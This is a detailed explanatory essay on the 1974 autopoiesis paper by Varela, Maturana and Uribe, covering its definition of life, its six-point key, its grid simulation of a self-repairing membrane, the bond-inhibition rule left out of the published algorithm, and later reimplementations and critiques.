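# The 1974 computer model of autopoiesis by Varela, Maturana and Uribe

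## What did the 1974 paper claim, and what was its computer model for?

Autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, is a theory of what makes a thing alive. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed it in Santiago in the early 1970s. Its central idea is that a living cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The theory reached English-speaking readers in May 1974, when Varela, Maturana and the engineer Ricardo Uribe published a ten-page article in the journal *BioSystems*. The article contained a definition, a checklist and a small computer simulation in which particles on a grid form a closed membrane and repair it.

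Scientists have mostly defined life with lists. Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, his introduction to the 1974 paper for an anthology of complexity science, sorts these lists into two classes. Some name the material ingredients of living things and their reactions, while others name typical phenomena, such as metabolism, growth, self-replication and evolution. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) instead asked what organization is necessary and sufficient for a system to be a living unit. They thought the great advances in molecular biology, genetics and evolutionary theory had led biologists to overemphasise isolated components and to neglect the question of what makes an organism a single, autonomous whole.

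### Organization, and the cell, the crystal and the ribosome

A unit (the authors wrote "unity") is anything an observer can treat as a whole. If it has components, certain relations between them make it the kind of thing it is, and these relations are its organization. Its structure is the particular set of components and relations that realizes the organization at a given time. The term "structure" comes from Maturana and Varela's 1973 book, as quoted by von Kamp (2002) in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a doctoral thesis that extends the simulation. Two systems built from different materials can therefore share an organization, and a system can replace all its parts and remain what it was.

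Some things can be defined by spatial relations alone. Varela, Maturana and Uribe give the example of a crystal, whose kind depends on how its parts are arranged. A cell, however, is a network of chemical reactions. These reactions produce molecules that take part in the same network and hold the cell together as a body distinct from its background. Matter passes through the cell all the time, and its form and specific reactions may change, but it remains a unit as long as the network keeps renewing itself in this way.

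From the cell comes the general definition. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, where the components

- take part, over and over, in the same network of production that produced them, and
- make that network a distinct unit in the space in which they exist.

The ribosome, the particle inside cells that assembles proteins, falls outside the definition because its activity does not put the ribosome itself together. Other processes in the cell do that, even though some of the ribosome's parts were made by other ribosomes. Varela and colleagues call such systems allopoietic, meaning that their operation produces something other than themselves.

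They also tied the definition to autonomy, in the sense that an autopoietic system can compensate for disturbances within some range by continuing to produce itself. If the network is disrupted, the unit disintegrates. An allopoietic system's existence depends on processes outside its organization rather than on its own operation.

In *The View from the Paradoxical World*, Uribe (1983) loosened the contrast between autopoietic and allopoietic systems by making both terms relative to an observer. On this view, a cell that is autopoietic to an outside observer is allopoietic with respect to the animal it belongs to. Even the simulated cell stops being autopoietic for anyone who knows the seed of its random-number generator, because that person can predict it. The 1974 definition does not depend on what an observer knows, so this looks more like a revision than a clarification.

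The definition still has a gap. It treats organization as a set of relations, but von Kamp found that Maturana and Varela never list those relations. He could not tell whether "autopoietic" names one organization common to all cells or a property that many different organizations have. Bacteria and cells with nuclei would have the same organization on the first reading, but might not on the second. The theory holds that an organism's organization stays constant while everything else changes, and this ambiguity makes that constancy hard to check in a particular case.

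### The six-point key

The paper includes a checklist for deciding whether a particular system is autopoietic. Each answer either settles the question or leads to the next step. The steps are given below in plain words.

1. Find out, by interacting with the unit, whether it has identifiable boundaries. If it has none, there is nothing to describe.
2. Look for components. A unit without describable components is an unanalysable whole, and so not autopoietic.
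3. Ask whether the unit is a mechanistic system, meaning that the properties of the components can account for how they interact and change.
4. Ask whether the boundary components form the boundary by themselves, through their preferences for certain neighbours and their interactions with one another. If they do not, the observer has drawn the boundary.
5. Ask whether interactions among the unit's components produce the boundary components. They may do so by transforming earlier components, or by transforming or joining outside elements that come in through the boundary.
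6. Ask the same about all the other components. A component that the unit does not produce is acceptable only if it is a permanent and necessary participant in producing others. A component that takes no part in producing any other rules the unit out.

The definition requires only a distinct unit in space, but the key also requires the unit to have a boundary that it makes itself. Elsewhere in the article, Varela and colleagues wrote that the necessary feature is a boundary that its own dynamics produce and that creates the conditions those dynamics need. This mutual dependence separates a cell from a reaction in a flask, which doesn't make the glass that encloses it.

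Step six first requires the unit to produce all its remaining components, but the same sentence then allows some that it does not produce. A later sentence seems to exclude them again. The exception is hard to reconcile with a definition based on circular production, and it matters for the simulation, which contains a catalyst that nothing in the model produces.

### Why reproduction comes second

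Varela and colleagues deliberately left reproduction out of both the definition and the key. They argued that a unit must exist before it can be reproduced, so its existence comes first both logically and in fact. They asked what organization is passed on when one living unit gives rise to another, whereas other biologists asked what makes a living system reproduce.

Their own account of reproduction follows from this. If the self-producing network extends throughout a unit, a cut can leave two fragments that each carry the whole network and continue as units of the same kind. Reproduction is basically this kind of fragmentation, and it takes place within autopoiesis. Evolution depends on reproduction, because it needs a history of successive units that are not all identical, and only reproduction can supply one. The authors accused biologists of confusing historical processes, such as evolution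 and individual development, with the organization of the individual, which does not depend on history.

The argument that the unit must come first is hard to fault, but one can accept it and still reserve the word "living" for units that belong to a reproducing, evolving line. A common definition in research on the origin of life does this, and is based mainly on self-replication and Darwinian evolution. A colony of bacteria that feeds and maintains itself without ever dividing is alive under the autopoietic definition but not under the Darwinian one. The Darwinian definition also has a difficulty, since it applies to populations and cannot be used to decide whether a single bacterium is alive.

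Coming first in time would not prove that autopoiesis *is* life. To prove that, the authors needed to show that all living systems are autopoietic and that all autopoietic systems are living. They considered the first claim clear from the biological evidence. For the second, they gave one sentence and a reference to Maturana and Varela's 1973 book, which they said had already proved that an autopoietic organization is enough for a system to show everything that living systems show. The article therefore does not contain the proof that its title claim depends on. The book's version of the claim, as von Kamp quotes it, is also narrower, because it makes autopoiesis necessary and sufficient for life only in physical space. The article omits that restriction at this point, just before it presents a simulation.

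### What the model was for

Varela and colleagues gave two uses for the simulation. It let them watch the autopoietic organization at work, and watch it arise spontaneously from separate components, in a system simpler than any known living one. They illustrated this with two sequences of computer printout. They also hoped the simulation might help in developing formal tools for analyzing and synthesizing autopoietic systems. The article contains an algorithm but no mathematics of autopoiesis.

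The model has three kinds of particle. Substrate (S) is the raw material, a catalyst (K) turns substrate into links (L), and links bond into chains that may close around a catalyst and be repaired from inside. Varela, Maturana and Uribe used the model to develop the comparison with the crystal. If every process stopped while a chain enclosed the catalyst, the particles would keep the same spatial relations, but the result would be a crystal. An open chain of the same links is allopoietic, because how the links are produced plays no part in what makes something a chain. They argued that the rules for the particles therefore do not contain the autopoietic organization, which is only one of several things those rules can produce.

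Varela, Maturana and Uribe called the simulated world a tessellation automaton, now usually known as a cellular automaton. It is a grid in which the contents of each position change by fixed rules. The mathematician John von Neumann had used such grids to study machines that copy themselves. They cite him, but they were interested in a unit that only keeps itself going.

Varela, Maturana and Uribe reasoned that a grid of particles could stand in for chemistry because it shares the features of molecules that they thought mattered. Molecules are distinguishable things in a space, and their interactions link up into chains of events. If organization is a matter of relations between processes, then one may replace physical space with any space, and molecules with any entities that have suitable properties, and still see a unit that maintains itself while its organization stays constant. These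 properties cannot be too simple, however. The particles needed specific interactions, ways of linking up, mobility and decay, all of which the three considered indispensable.

This will not persuade someone who doubts that life is purely a matter of organization, because replacing matter with a grid assumes that it is. Von Kamp reports one such objection, that simulated chemistries of this kind mostly ignore thermodynamics, so nothing in them needs energy to maintain itself. He replies that the original model was deliberately minimal and never aimed at realistic molecules. That seems fair for a model meant to illustrate a definition, but it is a weaker answer if the model is supposed to show what real molecules need.

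### From Santiago to *BioSystems*

Before the 1974 article, Varela and Maturana had trouble publishing their work on autopoiesis. Varela returned to Chile from his doctorate at Harvard in September 1970, and by the end of 1971 the two had a long manuscript. Leading journals rejected it and colleagues were lukewarm, but readers outside biology were warmer. Sáez Rubilar, in *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*, quotes a preface in which Varela remembered giving a copy to the social critic Ivan Illich in Mexico in January 1972, and Illich calling it a classic text by the next morning. The manuscript became the 1973 book *De máquinas y seres vivos*.

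The simulation dates from the same period. Uribe had taught and done research on digital and analogue systems at the University of Chile since 1960, according to the BCL's *Acerca del autor*. The University of Illinois Library's *Ricardo B. Uribe Papers, 1948-1997* include a 1972 draft with Varela as first author, subtitled "Modeling of a Minimal Case" and marked "second writing". The idea of a minimal model had therefore been written down more than a year before the article appeared.

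The paper came out in English largely thanks to the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois. According to Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster opened the laboratory in 1958 inside a department of electrical engineering and brought in cyberneticists, philosophers and visiting researchers, funded largely by the US Air Force and Navy. Von Foerster and Maturana had been friends since the 1960s. In the paper, Varela, Maturana and Uribe thank him and three other members of the laboratory for helping to sharpen the presentation. He also arranged its publication with the editors of *BioSystems*, according to Gaian Systems' *Francisco Varela in the Systems Counterculture*.

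By then Varela, who had supported President Salvador Allende, had lost his post after the military coup of September 1973 and gone into exile. Letelier (2022), in *Cybernetics in Chile*, credits von Foerster with doing all he could to keep many people in Chilean cybernetics safe. Uribe joined the BCL in 1974. The laboratory issued an English typescript of the 1973 book in 1975. Until then, English readers had the definition and the simulation without the argument meant to connect them to life.

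### A liposome that makes its own membrane

Varela, Maturana and Uribe thought chemists could already go beyond the grid model and attempt autopoiesis with real molecules. They suggested starting from liposomes, small closed bubbles of fatty membrane. A liposome would be autopoietic, they wrote, if reactions among its components produced or modified the membrane's own lipids, and if those reactions could run only at the concentrations that the membrane maintained. Nobody had yet tried such an experiment, but they wrote that experiments of this kind might hold a key to the origin of life.

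In the early 1990s the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and his group in Zürich came close with micelles, tiny clusters of soap-like molecules. The micelles took up an oily precursor, ethyl caprylate, and sped up its conversion into caprylate, the molecule they were made of. More micelles then formed, which accelerated the process. The group had made a boundary that produces more of itself, but through a single reaction at the surface, with no network of reactions inside.

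## How does the simulated membrane form and repair itself?

Luisi's micelles made their boundary through a single reaction. The 1974 grid model has three. One makes links, another joins them into chains, and the third breaks them down. Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes them as chemical equations, where Lₙ stands for a chain of n links:

- Composition: K + 2S → K + L. A catalyst turns two substrate particles into one link and comes out unchanged.
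- Concatenation: Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁. Another link bonds to the end of a chain.
- Disintegration: L → 2S. A link breaks down into two substrate particles.

In Dubois and Holmberg's (2010) restatement of the model, a link can have at most two bonds, so chains never branch. A link with no bonds is free, a link with one is the end of a chain, and a link with two is in the middle. An open chain becomes a ring if its two ends bond to each other or to the same free link. Both free and bonded links can disintegrate, and a link that does so loses its bonds.

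### The grid and one time step

Each position on the grid holds one particle or none. Dubois and Holmberg say the original grid was 15 by 15. At the start, the grid contains one or more catalysts, and substrate fills every other position. Empty positions, or holes, appear only once composition begins, because composition turns two particles into one.

The appendix to *Autopoiesis* ranks the particles by "mass", with substrate the lightest, then links, then catalysts. The model has no forces or momentum, so the ranking only determines which particles can displace others. Substrate can move only into holes. A free link can also displace substrate, and a catalyst can displace both substrate and free links. Bonded links do not move.

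The program goes through the same sequence in every time step.

1. Substrate moves into holes. For each hole, the program picks one of the four positions above, below, left or right of it, and moves the particle there into the hole. (As written, the instruction covers free links too.) If the chosen position contains a bonded link, the program looks at the position beyond it. A substrate particle there jumps across the link into the hole.
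2. Free links move. Each one tries a random direction, again out of four. It stays put if it meets another link or a catalyst, and it moves into a hole if it finds one. If it meets substrate, it pushes the substrate into a nearby hole, or swaps places with it when there is no hole to use.
3. Catalysts move in the same way, but they can also push a free link aside or swap places with it. Only a bonded link or another catalyst stops them.
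4. Catalysts make links. A catalyst needs two substrate particles among its eight neighbours, diagonals included, and the two must also lie next to each other. One of them becomes a free link, and the other disappears and leaves a hole. Each catalyst makes at most one link per time step.
5. Links decay. For every link, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and removes the link if the number is below a fixed decay probability.
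6. Broken chains try to rebond. After each removal, the program looks for loose chain ends around the gap and bonds any that can reach each other. It then tries again, this time including free links next to the gap.

Whenever the program moves or makes a free link, it immediately checks whether the link can bond to a neighbour, rather than leaving bonding to a separate step. It tries chain ends first. If it finds two or more suitable ends, it bonds the link to two of them at once, and it tries other free links only if it finds fewer than two. This order favours joining existing chains over starting new ones. It also suits repair, since a gap in a ring has a chain end on either side.

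The bonding rule also forbids angles of less than 90 degrees between a link's two bonds. Bonds can run diagonally, so the possible angles are 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees, and the rule excludes only 45. Without this restriction, three links that all touched one another could close into a triangle with nothing inside. The published version permits right angles, although Battle describes it as allowing only obtuse ones.

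### What can cross the membrane

Free links and catalysts cannot enter a position that a bonded link occupies. Particles move only up, down, left or right, so they cannot slip between two links that touch at their corners. A closed chain therefore traps every link and catalyst inside it. Substrate can cross by the jump in the first step, but only where the chain is one link thick and there is a hole on the far side.

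The published rule lets substrate cross the membrane in either direction, although Dubois and Holmberg write that it passes only from the outside to the inside. A hole on either side can draw substrate through from the other. But composition keeps opening holes next to the catalyst, so as long as the cell is making links, it tends to take in substrate without needing a pump.

Varela, Maturana and Uribe built the membrane's selectivity into the model by assuming, in the main text, that substrate can penetrate an enclosure and the catalyst cannot. The program closes the chain of links without further help. Once the chain has closed, the assumed difference between particles separates an inside from an outside, which no single link could do. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) describes the permeability slightly differently, as zero for the catalyst, very low for links and high for substrate.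 Under the 1974 rules, a link cannot pass through an intact membrane, so "very low" fits only if one counts the links that escape while the membrane has a gap.

### A cell closes, breaks and closes again

A run starts with no holes or links. The catalyst swaps places with a neighbouring substrate particle, then makes the first link and the first hole. With a single catalyst, ten links take at least ten time steps to accumulate, and usually longer, because older links decay in the meantime. Every new link appears beside the catalyst. Links that meet there bond and stop moving, so chains tend to build up around the catalyst.

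Battle reran the process with a program based on Varela's algorithm and printed some of the stages. The first link appeared at step 1 and the first bonds at step 3. At step 8 the rule on angles kept the uppermost link from bonding with the one directly below it. The lower link was in the way until it decayed, and by step 16 the remaining links had rebonded into a closed ring around the catalyst. So decay, which later threatens the membrane, helped to complete it in this run.

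The first of the two printed sequences in *Autopoiesis* also ends with a chain closed around the catalyst. Any links the catalyst makes after that are trapped inside. Von Kamp, describing a later version of the model, notes that free links reach a relatively high concentration inside the cell, and that production continues as long as there is enough substrate in the world and enough space in the cell. Space can run out quickly in a small ring. Once free links fill most of the interior, the catalyst may no longer have two adjacent substrate particles beside it, and production stops until some links decay or move away.

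In the second sequence, a membrane link decays and the cell repairs the damage. If the two loose ends are neighbours, they can bond directly, and the ring closes with one link fewer. Otherwise, the repair requires a free link. Substrate soon fills the gap and would block the repair without the ranking by "mass", which lets links push substrate aside. A free link that moves into the gap displaces the substrate and bonds to the chain end on either side, if the angle allows it. This works only if free links remain, and McMullin and Varela (1997) found that the process depends on a bonding rule missing from the published algorithm.

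Free links in the program move at random whether the membrane is whole or broken. No instruction directs them towards a gap or makes the catalyst work faster when there is one. The rest of the membrane helps with the repair by keeping these links nearby until one reaches the gap, whereas links made in the open could drift off in any direction. Varela later described a break in the membrane as the start of an action on whatever is missing, though he added that he was not attributing a purpose to the cell. His description suggests a more directed response than the program contains.

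### Why larger rings break more often

Varela, Maturana and Uribe wrote that no structure can maintain itself unless the decay probability is below about 0.01 per time step, and that a closed chain needs roughly ten links to have any space inside. Ten links can surround a block of two by three positions if the ring cuts diagonally across the corners, which leaves room for a catalyst and five other particles. The bonding rules alone would allow smaller rings, such as four links touching corner to corner around a single position. But a catalyst sealed in there could never make a link, because its only substrate neighbours would be at the four diagonal positions outside the ring, and no two of those are next to each other.

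At a decay probability of 0.01, a link lasts for 100 time steps on average, and a ring of ten links loses one about every ten steps. The chance that all ten links survive a given step is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Without repair, the chance that the ring is still whole drops just below one half after seven steps and below 1 per cent after fifty. A cell that lasts for a few hundred steps must therefore have replaced its membrane several times or shrunk.

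The odds get worse as the ring grows because more links can fail. The table uses the same decay probability of 0.01, and its last column also assumes that the ring always regains its full size.

| Links in the ring | Chance of no loss in one step | Average losses in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 100 |

The supply of new links does not grow with the membrane, because one catalyst makes at most one link per step. A ring of 100 links would use up the catalyst's whole output even if every new link went straight to a gap. Real losses are higher, since free links decay too. Free links also have further to travel in a large cell, and because they move at random, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the travel time. The authors listed three chance events that every repair depends on: substrate passing through the membrane, the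 production of a new link, and the movement of that link to the right place. They concluded that decay strongly limits how large a membrane can be.

Small rings also need to close gaps quickly. If a gap in a ten-link ring stays open for five steps, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of the nine remaining links decays in that time. Free links and the catalyst can also escape through the gap. If the catalyst escapes, new links appear outside the ring, and the old membrane loses its source of replacements.

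At a decay probability of 0.1, a ring of ten links would lose one link per step on average, which is as many as a single catalyst can make, so the cell could not last. Repair becomes fast enough somewhere below that probability, but this arithmetic does not show where. The authors put the upper limit at about 0.01 and did not report the trials behind that figure.

### Why a frozen cell would be a crystal

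Continual loss and replacement also distinguish the running cell from the crystal that Varela, Maturana and Uribe say it would become if every process stopped. They use "crystal" to mean something that a list of positions and bonds would describe completely, not a repeating lattice.

The catalyst makes links, the links form a membrane, and the membrane keeps the catalyst and spare links close enough together for the next repair. Individual links come and go while this circle of processes persists, so a list of its parts could not define the running cell. Varela later called this circular relationship reciprocal causality, meaning that the local rules produce the closed membrane, which in turn affects how particles spread and where they can react.

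A printout of the running cell could be identical to a printout of the frozen one, so no single picture can show that something is autopoietic in Varela, Maturana and Uribe's sense. They needed sequences to make their case. Autopoiesis also has to be a property of a stretch of time, because nothing in the simulation moves between time steps, and it would be odd to say that the cell turns into a crystal and back again at every step.

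A cell in which only decay stops is a harder case than one in which everything stops, because the fully stopped cell is obviously lifeless. Without decay, particles would continue to move and the catalyst would continue to make links until it ran out of room. But the membrane would never lose a link, and since all its links would already have two bonds, it could never take up a new one. This ring would outlast every other cell in the model. By Varela, Maturana and Uribe's reasoning, however, it would have stopped producing itself, because nothing made inside it would ever become part of its boundary. They listed decay among the properties that the model could not do without. Staying in one piece is therefore not enough for a cell to count as autopoietic.

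### Two printouts and a missing instruction

The only evidence that the model behaves as described is the two printed sequences. Varela, Maturana and Uribe report no success rates or repeated trials, so readers cannot tell how many runs failed to produce a closed ring, how often a broken one recovered, or how long a typical cell survived. The sequences show that closure and repair can happen, which may be all that an illustration of a definition requires, but they are poor evidence that either happens reliably. The second sequence is stronger evidence than the first, because an intact ring may have survived by luck. Even without repair, a ring of ten links has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten steps without losing a link.

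The printed instructions also differ from the description of the model in how links decay. In the introduction to the appendix, links disintegrate back into substrate. Battle writes this reaction as L → 2S, as do Dubois and Holmberg. But step 5.11 of the algorithm, which carries out the decay, only includes an instruction to remove the link, not to put any substrate back.

If each link turns back into two substrate particles when it decays, the material can be reused indefinitely. The number of holes then always equals the number of links, since composition adds one of each and decay removes one of each. If the program only removes the link, each decay permanently loses two particles' worth of substrate. A 15-by-15 grid with one catalyst starts with 224 substrate particles, enough for 112 links. At one link per step, the cell could use up all its substrate in 112 steps, after which it would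 have no means of repair.

The algorithm doesn't specify where a programmer who restores the missing substrate should put it. One particle can take the link's place, but the other needs a hole, and the nearest one may be some distance away. In their own program, Dubois and Holmberg delayed a link's decay until two positions next to it were empty. The missing substrate is easy to spot and fairly easy to fix. McMullin (1997), who reviewed the algorithm in order to program it again, also found a number of significant discrepancies between it and the printed results.

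## Why did the published rules fail, and what made later versions work?

McMullin, who taught electronic engineering at Dublin City University, had wanted to revisit Varela's simulation for some years. In 1993, The Observer, an electronic newsletter on autopoiesis, published his plan to do so with a student. When he reviewed the algorithm, he checked separately whether the printed instructions were clear and consistent and whether they could have produced the printed results.

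Anyone programming the algorithm in the appendix to *Autopoiesis* has to guess at some steps. When a free link lies next to two or more chain ends, rule 6.3 bonds it to two of them without checking the angle between the new bonds, although the rules require that check when the second partner is a free link. The program also lists all the free links before moving any of them, so a link late in the list may have gained a bond before its turn. Bonded links cannot move, but the rules include no step for checking again. Dubois and Holmberg called the algorithm "a bit ambiguous" and, citing McMullin, wrote that the software obviously did not fully match the text.

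Guesses like these change the details of a run, but they probably don't explain why the cell in the 1974 paper repaired itself when cells built from the printed rules did not. The explanation came from the original program. Varela allowed McMullin to publish some old documentation and FORTRAN IV source code as an appendix to the review. McMullin compared the code with the printed results and found an interaction that no description of the model had included. The code belonged to an early version, so it may not be exactly what produced the 1974 printouts, but the interaction prevents a failure that follows from the printed rules alone.

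### How the links lock together

The rules that build the membrane hinder its repair once it has closed. Free links bond wherever they can, and bonded links cannot move, so new links inside the membrane bond to one another instead of staying free to fill a gap when one opens.

In a ten-link ring this happens quickly. The interior is two positions by three, and 11 of its 15 pairs of positions are neighbours, so two free links are very likely to meet. The catalyst can make two links in two time steps, whereas the ring loses its first link after about ten steps on average if the decay probability is 0.01. By then the links inside have probably bonded, and the ends of their chain bond to any link that forms later. Bonded links also block the catalyst, which cannot push them aside.

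Two links that have bonded to each other separate only when one of them decays. This takes 50 steps on average, and the membrane loses about five links in that time. A bonded pair cannot travel to a break, but it can still mend one right beside it if the angles are suitable, because the rebonding rule can then join the pair's two ends to the two loose ends of the membrane.

Dubois and Holmberg describe a Pascal program by Mingers and colleagues (1997) that started with a finished membrane and a catalyst already inside, so it did not depend on luck to form a cell. It still failed, and Dubois and Holmberg blamed links that bonded too early and were then unavailable for repair.

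Battle's program, also based on the 1974 algorithm, formed a closed ring around its catalyst. This is consistent with the failure of the published rules, because early bonding helps a ring to close and the stages Battle printed end with the closure. The published rules can produce something like the first of the two 1974 sequences, but they have trouble with the second, in which the cell repairs itself.

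### Chain-based bond inhibition

The missing rule prevents two links from bonding if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. McMullin and Varela called it chain-based bond inhibition and found it critical to the behaviour the model was supposed to show.

Every link in an intact membrane has two bonds, so the membrane prevents bonding in all the positions beside it. In the ten-link ring, those positions make up the whole interior. A 12-link ring can enclose a three-by-three block of positions. The centre of the block does not touch the membrane, but a free link there still cannot bond because all its possible partners are beside the membrane. New links therefore stay free and drift until they decay or reach a gap in the membrane.

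When a membrane link decays, the links on either side of it drop to one bond each and no longer inhibit bonding. A free link that moves into the gap can then bond to both.

However, von Kamp's definition is slightly too strict for this to work. Each loose end lies next to the following link in the chain, which has two bonds, so if the rule applied to loose ends as well as free links, it would forbid the repair too. Cells persisted in McMullin and Varela's new model, so their program presumably exempted chain ends or tested only the surroundings of the free link. If it tested only those surroundings, one free link could fill a single gap anywhere in the ten-link ring, because no link with two bonds touches the empty position.

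The omission affects the paper's advice to chemists as well as the program. Varela, Maturana and Uribe listed the properties their particles needed, and offered the list to chemists as a clue to which molecules to look for. Unless "specificity of interactions" includes inhibition, the list left out the requirement that the cell's building blocks not join up with one another before they reach the membrane.

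### A new program for the old chemistry

McMullin wrote a new program, SCL, using a simulation toolkit called Swarm, rather than just adding the missing rule to the old algorithm. In a second report, he explained that he had "essentially set aside" the 1974 instructions and kept only the general reactions between substrate, catalyst and links (McMullin, 1997).

SCL differs from the 1974 model in several details. In von Kamp's description, its grid wraps around at the edges, and particles move by swapping places with randomly chosen neighbours. A link absorbs a substrate particle from a neighbouring position and later releases it into any hole beside the link, whereas in 1974 substrate jumped over the membrane. Bonded links do not move in either model.

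McMullin and Varela reported, as initial results, that autopoietic organization emerged spontaneously in the new model and persisted. The 1974 chemistry can therefore work when it includes bond inhibition. Adding only that instruction to the 1974 algorithm might not be enough, because McMullin also changed many other things.

### Why larger cells needed another rule

Bond inhibition reaches only one position in from the membrane. That is enough in a small cell, but a 42-link ring with its corners cut off can enclose 10 by 11 positions. The middle 8 by 9, or 65 per cent of the interior, do not touch the membrane. Free links that meet there can bond and lock together as they did under the printed rules, and the catalyst will often be there, making more.

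In 2001 McMullin and Dominique Groß addressed this in SCL-GRO, a version of SCL in which cells could grow. They changed the rules so that two free links could never bond to each other to start a chain. A free link can bond only to the end of an existing chain, and a closed membrane has no ends, so links inside stay mobile in a cell of any size. But this also means that a membrane cannot form from loose links, so a run has to start with one in place. SCL-GRO therefore could not show a cell forming spontaneously, which was half of what the 1974 model was meant to show.

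McMullin and Groß also made membranes mobile, as von Kamp did in SCL-DIV, whose cells can divide. They added "smart repair" as well, which wrote some of the repair into the rules instead of leaving all of it to chance encounters between links and gaps. A membrane that stays closed in SCL-GRO is therefore weaker evidence that the chemistry can repair a cell unaided.

Dubois and Holmberg later used a similar method to keep links from locking together, though they described their aim as adding anticipation to the model. In their automaton, free links bond only to links already in a membrane, never to each other. The catalyst starts a membrane by placing bonded links two positions away from itself, each labeled for the north, east, south or west side of the cell. After 500 steps, a 15-by-15 grid with three catalysts had two complete cells, one of which enclosed two catalysts.

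This solves the starting problem that SCL-GRO had, but the instructions now specify much of the cell's shape. Dubois and Holmberg concluded that anticipation can make an artificial cell significantly more viable, but they showed only this one run, with no run without anticipation for comparison.

### A cell without a grid

Early bonding is so damaging on the original grid because bonded links can't move. Battle's *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* removed this restriction by replacing the grid with a physics engine made for video games. Particles have a shape, a mass and a velocity, random forces push them around, and they react when they collide. The catalyst makes a link only when two substrate particles touch it at once. Bonds act as joints between moving particles, so a chain can bend and drift.

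Battle used the three 1974 reactions and no inhibition rule. Links inside the membrane can still bond to one another too soon, but the resulting chain can still move and may reach a gap. The catalyst is also large enough to hold the links around it apart, which mostly prevents them from closing into tight, useless rings. Battle calls enclosures with no catalyst inside "zombies", because they cannot repair themselves. Their links eventually decay into substrate, which can be used again.

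Other models rely less on a grid. Wang, Doursat and Bourgine (2014), in *A Hybrid Off/On-Lattice Model of Emergence and Maintenance Autopoiesis*, let free molecules move through continuous space but kept the membrane's parts in a regular arrangement. The particle system in *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles* (2023) starts with randomly scattered components. These form vesicles, which can pass on their contents when they reproduce.

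In *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, Battle ran the simulation with and without bonding, starting with 500 substrate particles each time, and tracked the numbers of substrate particles, links and bonds. Over 30 minutes, there were 12.46 links on average with bonding and 17.56 without it. Battle attributes the difference to the membrane, which limits how much substrate reaches the catalyst. That is plausible, but a clump of bonded links could also shield the catalyst without forming a closed ring. Battle did not report how often broken membranes closed again or how long cells lasted.

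Battle also built a simpler numerical model with a ready-made compartment. The number of links inside settled at about 6.6 regardless of how much substrate the model started with. This stability follows from the rate chosen for substrate entering through the boundary, although Battle interpreted it as a goal that the system maintains. The rate is 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of links, so it does not depend on the amount of substrate outside. At equilibrium, this inflow must equal the rate at which decaying links send substrate back outside, which is 0.02L. That gives L(L + 1) = 50, or L ≈ 6.6.

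### The case for publishing the program

The 1974 article set out its algorithm in numbered steps over several pages but left out a rule that the cell depended on. The rule did not appear in print for 23 years. McMullin and Varela used this history to argue that researchers should publish complete, detailed software models alongside the usual summaries of results, as new technology was making this practical.

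The argument is good, but the code alone was not enough. McMullin found the bond inhibition rule by comparing the program with the printed results. If Varela, Maturana and Uribe had published only their FORTRAN, later researchers could have run the cell without noticing that bond inhibition kept it going. Readers who have both the code and a written description can check one against the other and find what the description left out.

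Rules published online can also become unavailable if nobody maintains the website. Dubois and Holmberg left McMullin's refined algorithm out of their 2010 paper for lack of space and directed readers to a website instead.

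## Is the simulated cell autopoietic, and what did artificial life take from it?

McMullin and Varela showed that the 1974 chemistry can sustain a cell once the missing bonding rule is in place. That left open whether the cell meets the definition that Varela, Maturana and Uribe built it to illustrate. Von Kamp, who wrote his thesis under McMullin, checked the cell against the six-point key and concluded that it fails in both the 1974 version and SCL.

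The cell easily passes some steps of the key. It has components because it consists of separate particles, and it is a mechanistic system because the rules for those particles account for everything it does. The disputes are about its boundary and its catalyst.

### Does a broken cell repair itself, or does a new one form?

When a membrane link decays, the catalyst is left inside an open chain. Von Kamp argues that this chain is a membrane with a hole in it only to someone looking at the printout. The key requires the boundary components to form the boundary through their own interactions, but links in this model hold one another in place only by bonding, and the loose ends on either side of the gap don't interact. By this argument, the open chain is not a boundary, and what remains is no longer an autopoietic unit. A free link that later fills the gap therefore completes a new cell rather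 than repairing the old one.

He finds some support in the caption to the second printed sequence, where the authors wrote that the production of links "re-establishes" the unit, since only something that has lapsed can be re-established. Maturana and Varela also wrote in their 1973 book that a unit can change how it produces itself only "through uninterrupted autopoiesis". The theorist Gail Fleischaker had argued in 1992 that an autopoietic unit needs a boundary that is always intact.

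Still, this is an odd way to describe what the printouts show. A ten-link ring loses a link about every ten steps, so on von Kamp's reading a run of 300 steps could contain as many as thirty successive cells. Varela, Maturana and Uribe meant such a run to show one cell that survives by replacing its parts. They could reply that autopoiesis is a property of a stretch of time, not of a single step, so a short gap is part of the process. But as von Kamp points out, nobody can tell during the gap whether a free link will arrive. If they are right, whether the broken cell is still autopoietic would depend on what happens later.

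The reply is more convincing for real membranes than for the model. When a biologist pricks a cell with a fine needle, the hole usually closes, and nobody thinks a new cell has formed. But the edges of a small hole in a fatty membrane interact, because contact with water makes an exposed edge unstable and tends to pull the hole shut. The loose ends in the 1974 model have no comparable interaction. Von Kamp called his requirement very conservative, and it is hard to fault as a reading of the key. It is harder to defend under the general definition, which doesn't mention a boundary.

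Milan Zeleny, who programmed a similar model in the language APL in the 1970s, took the opposite view, that the breaks were essential. He described the cell as renewing itself by repeatedly rupturing and closing, and proposed the name "pulsating systems". He held that a system that was always closed or always open could not be autopoietic. He extended the idea to all living systems, including societies.

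The 1974 rules produce little rhythm. Links decay at random, so an intact ring is no more likely to break after a hundred steps than after one. Zeleny's condition also seems to rule out healthy bacteria, which add and replace membrane molecules without periodically opening. He had noticed that the simulated cell spends part of its life broken, but he treated this weakness of a membrane one link thick as a general law of life.

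### A catalyst that nothing makes

The catalyst makes every link in the cell, but nothing produces the catalyst itself. The cell therefore satisfies step six of the key only through the exception for permanent components, and von Kamp thinks this exception contradicts the definition of autopoiesis.

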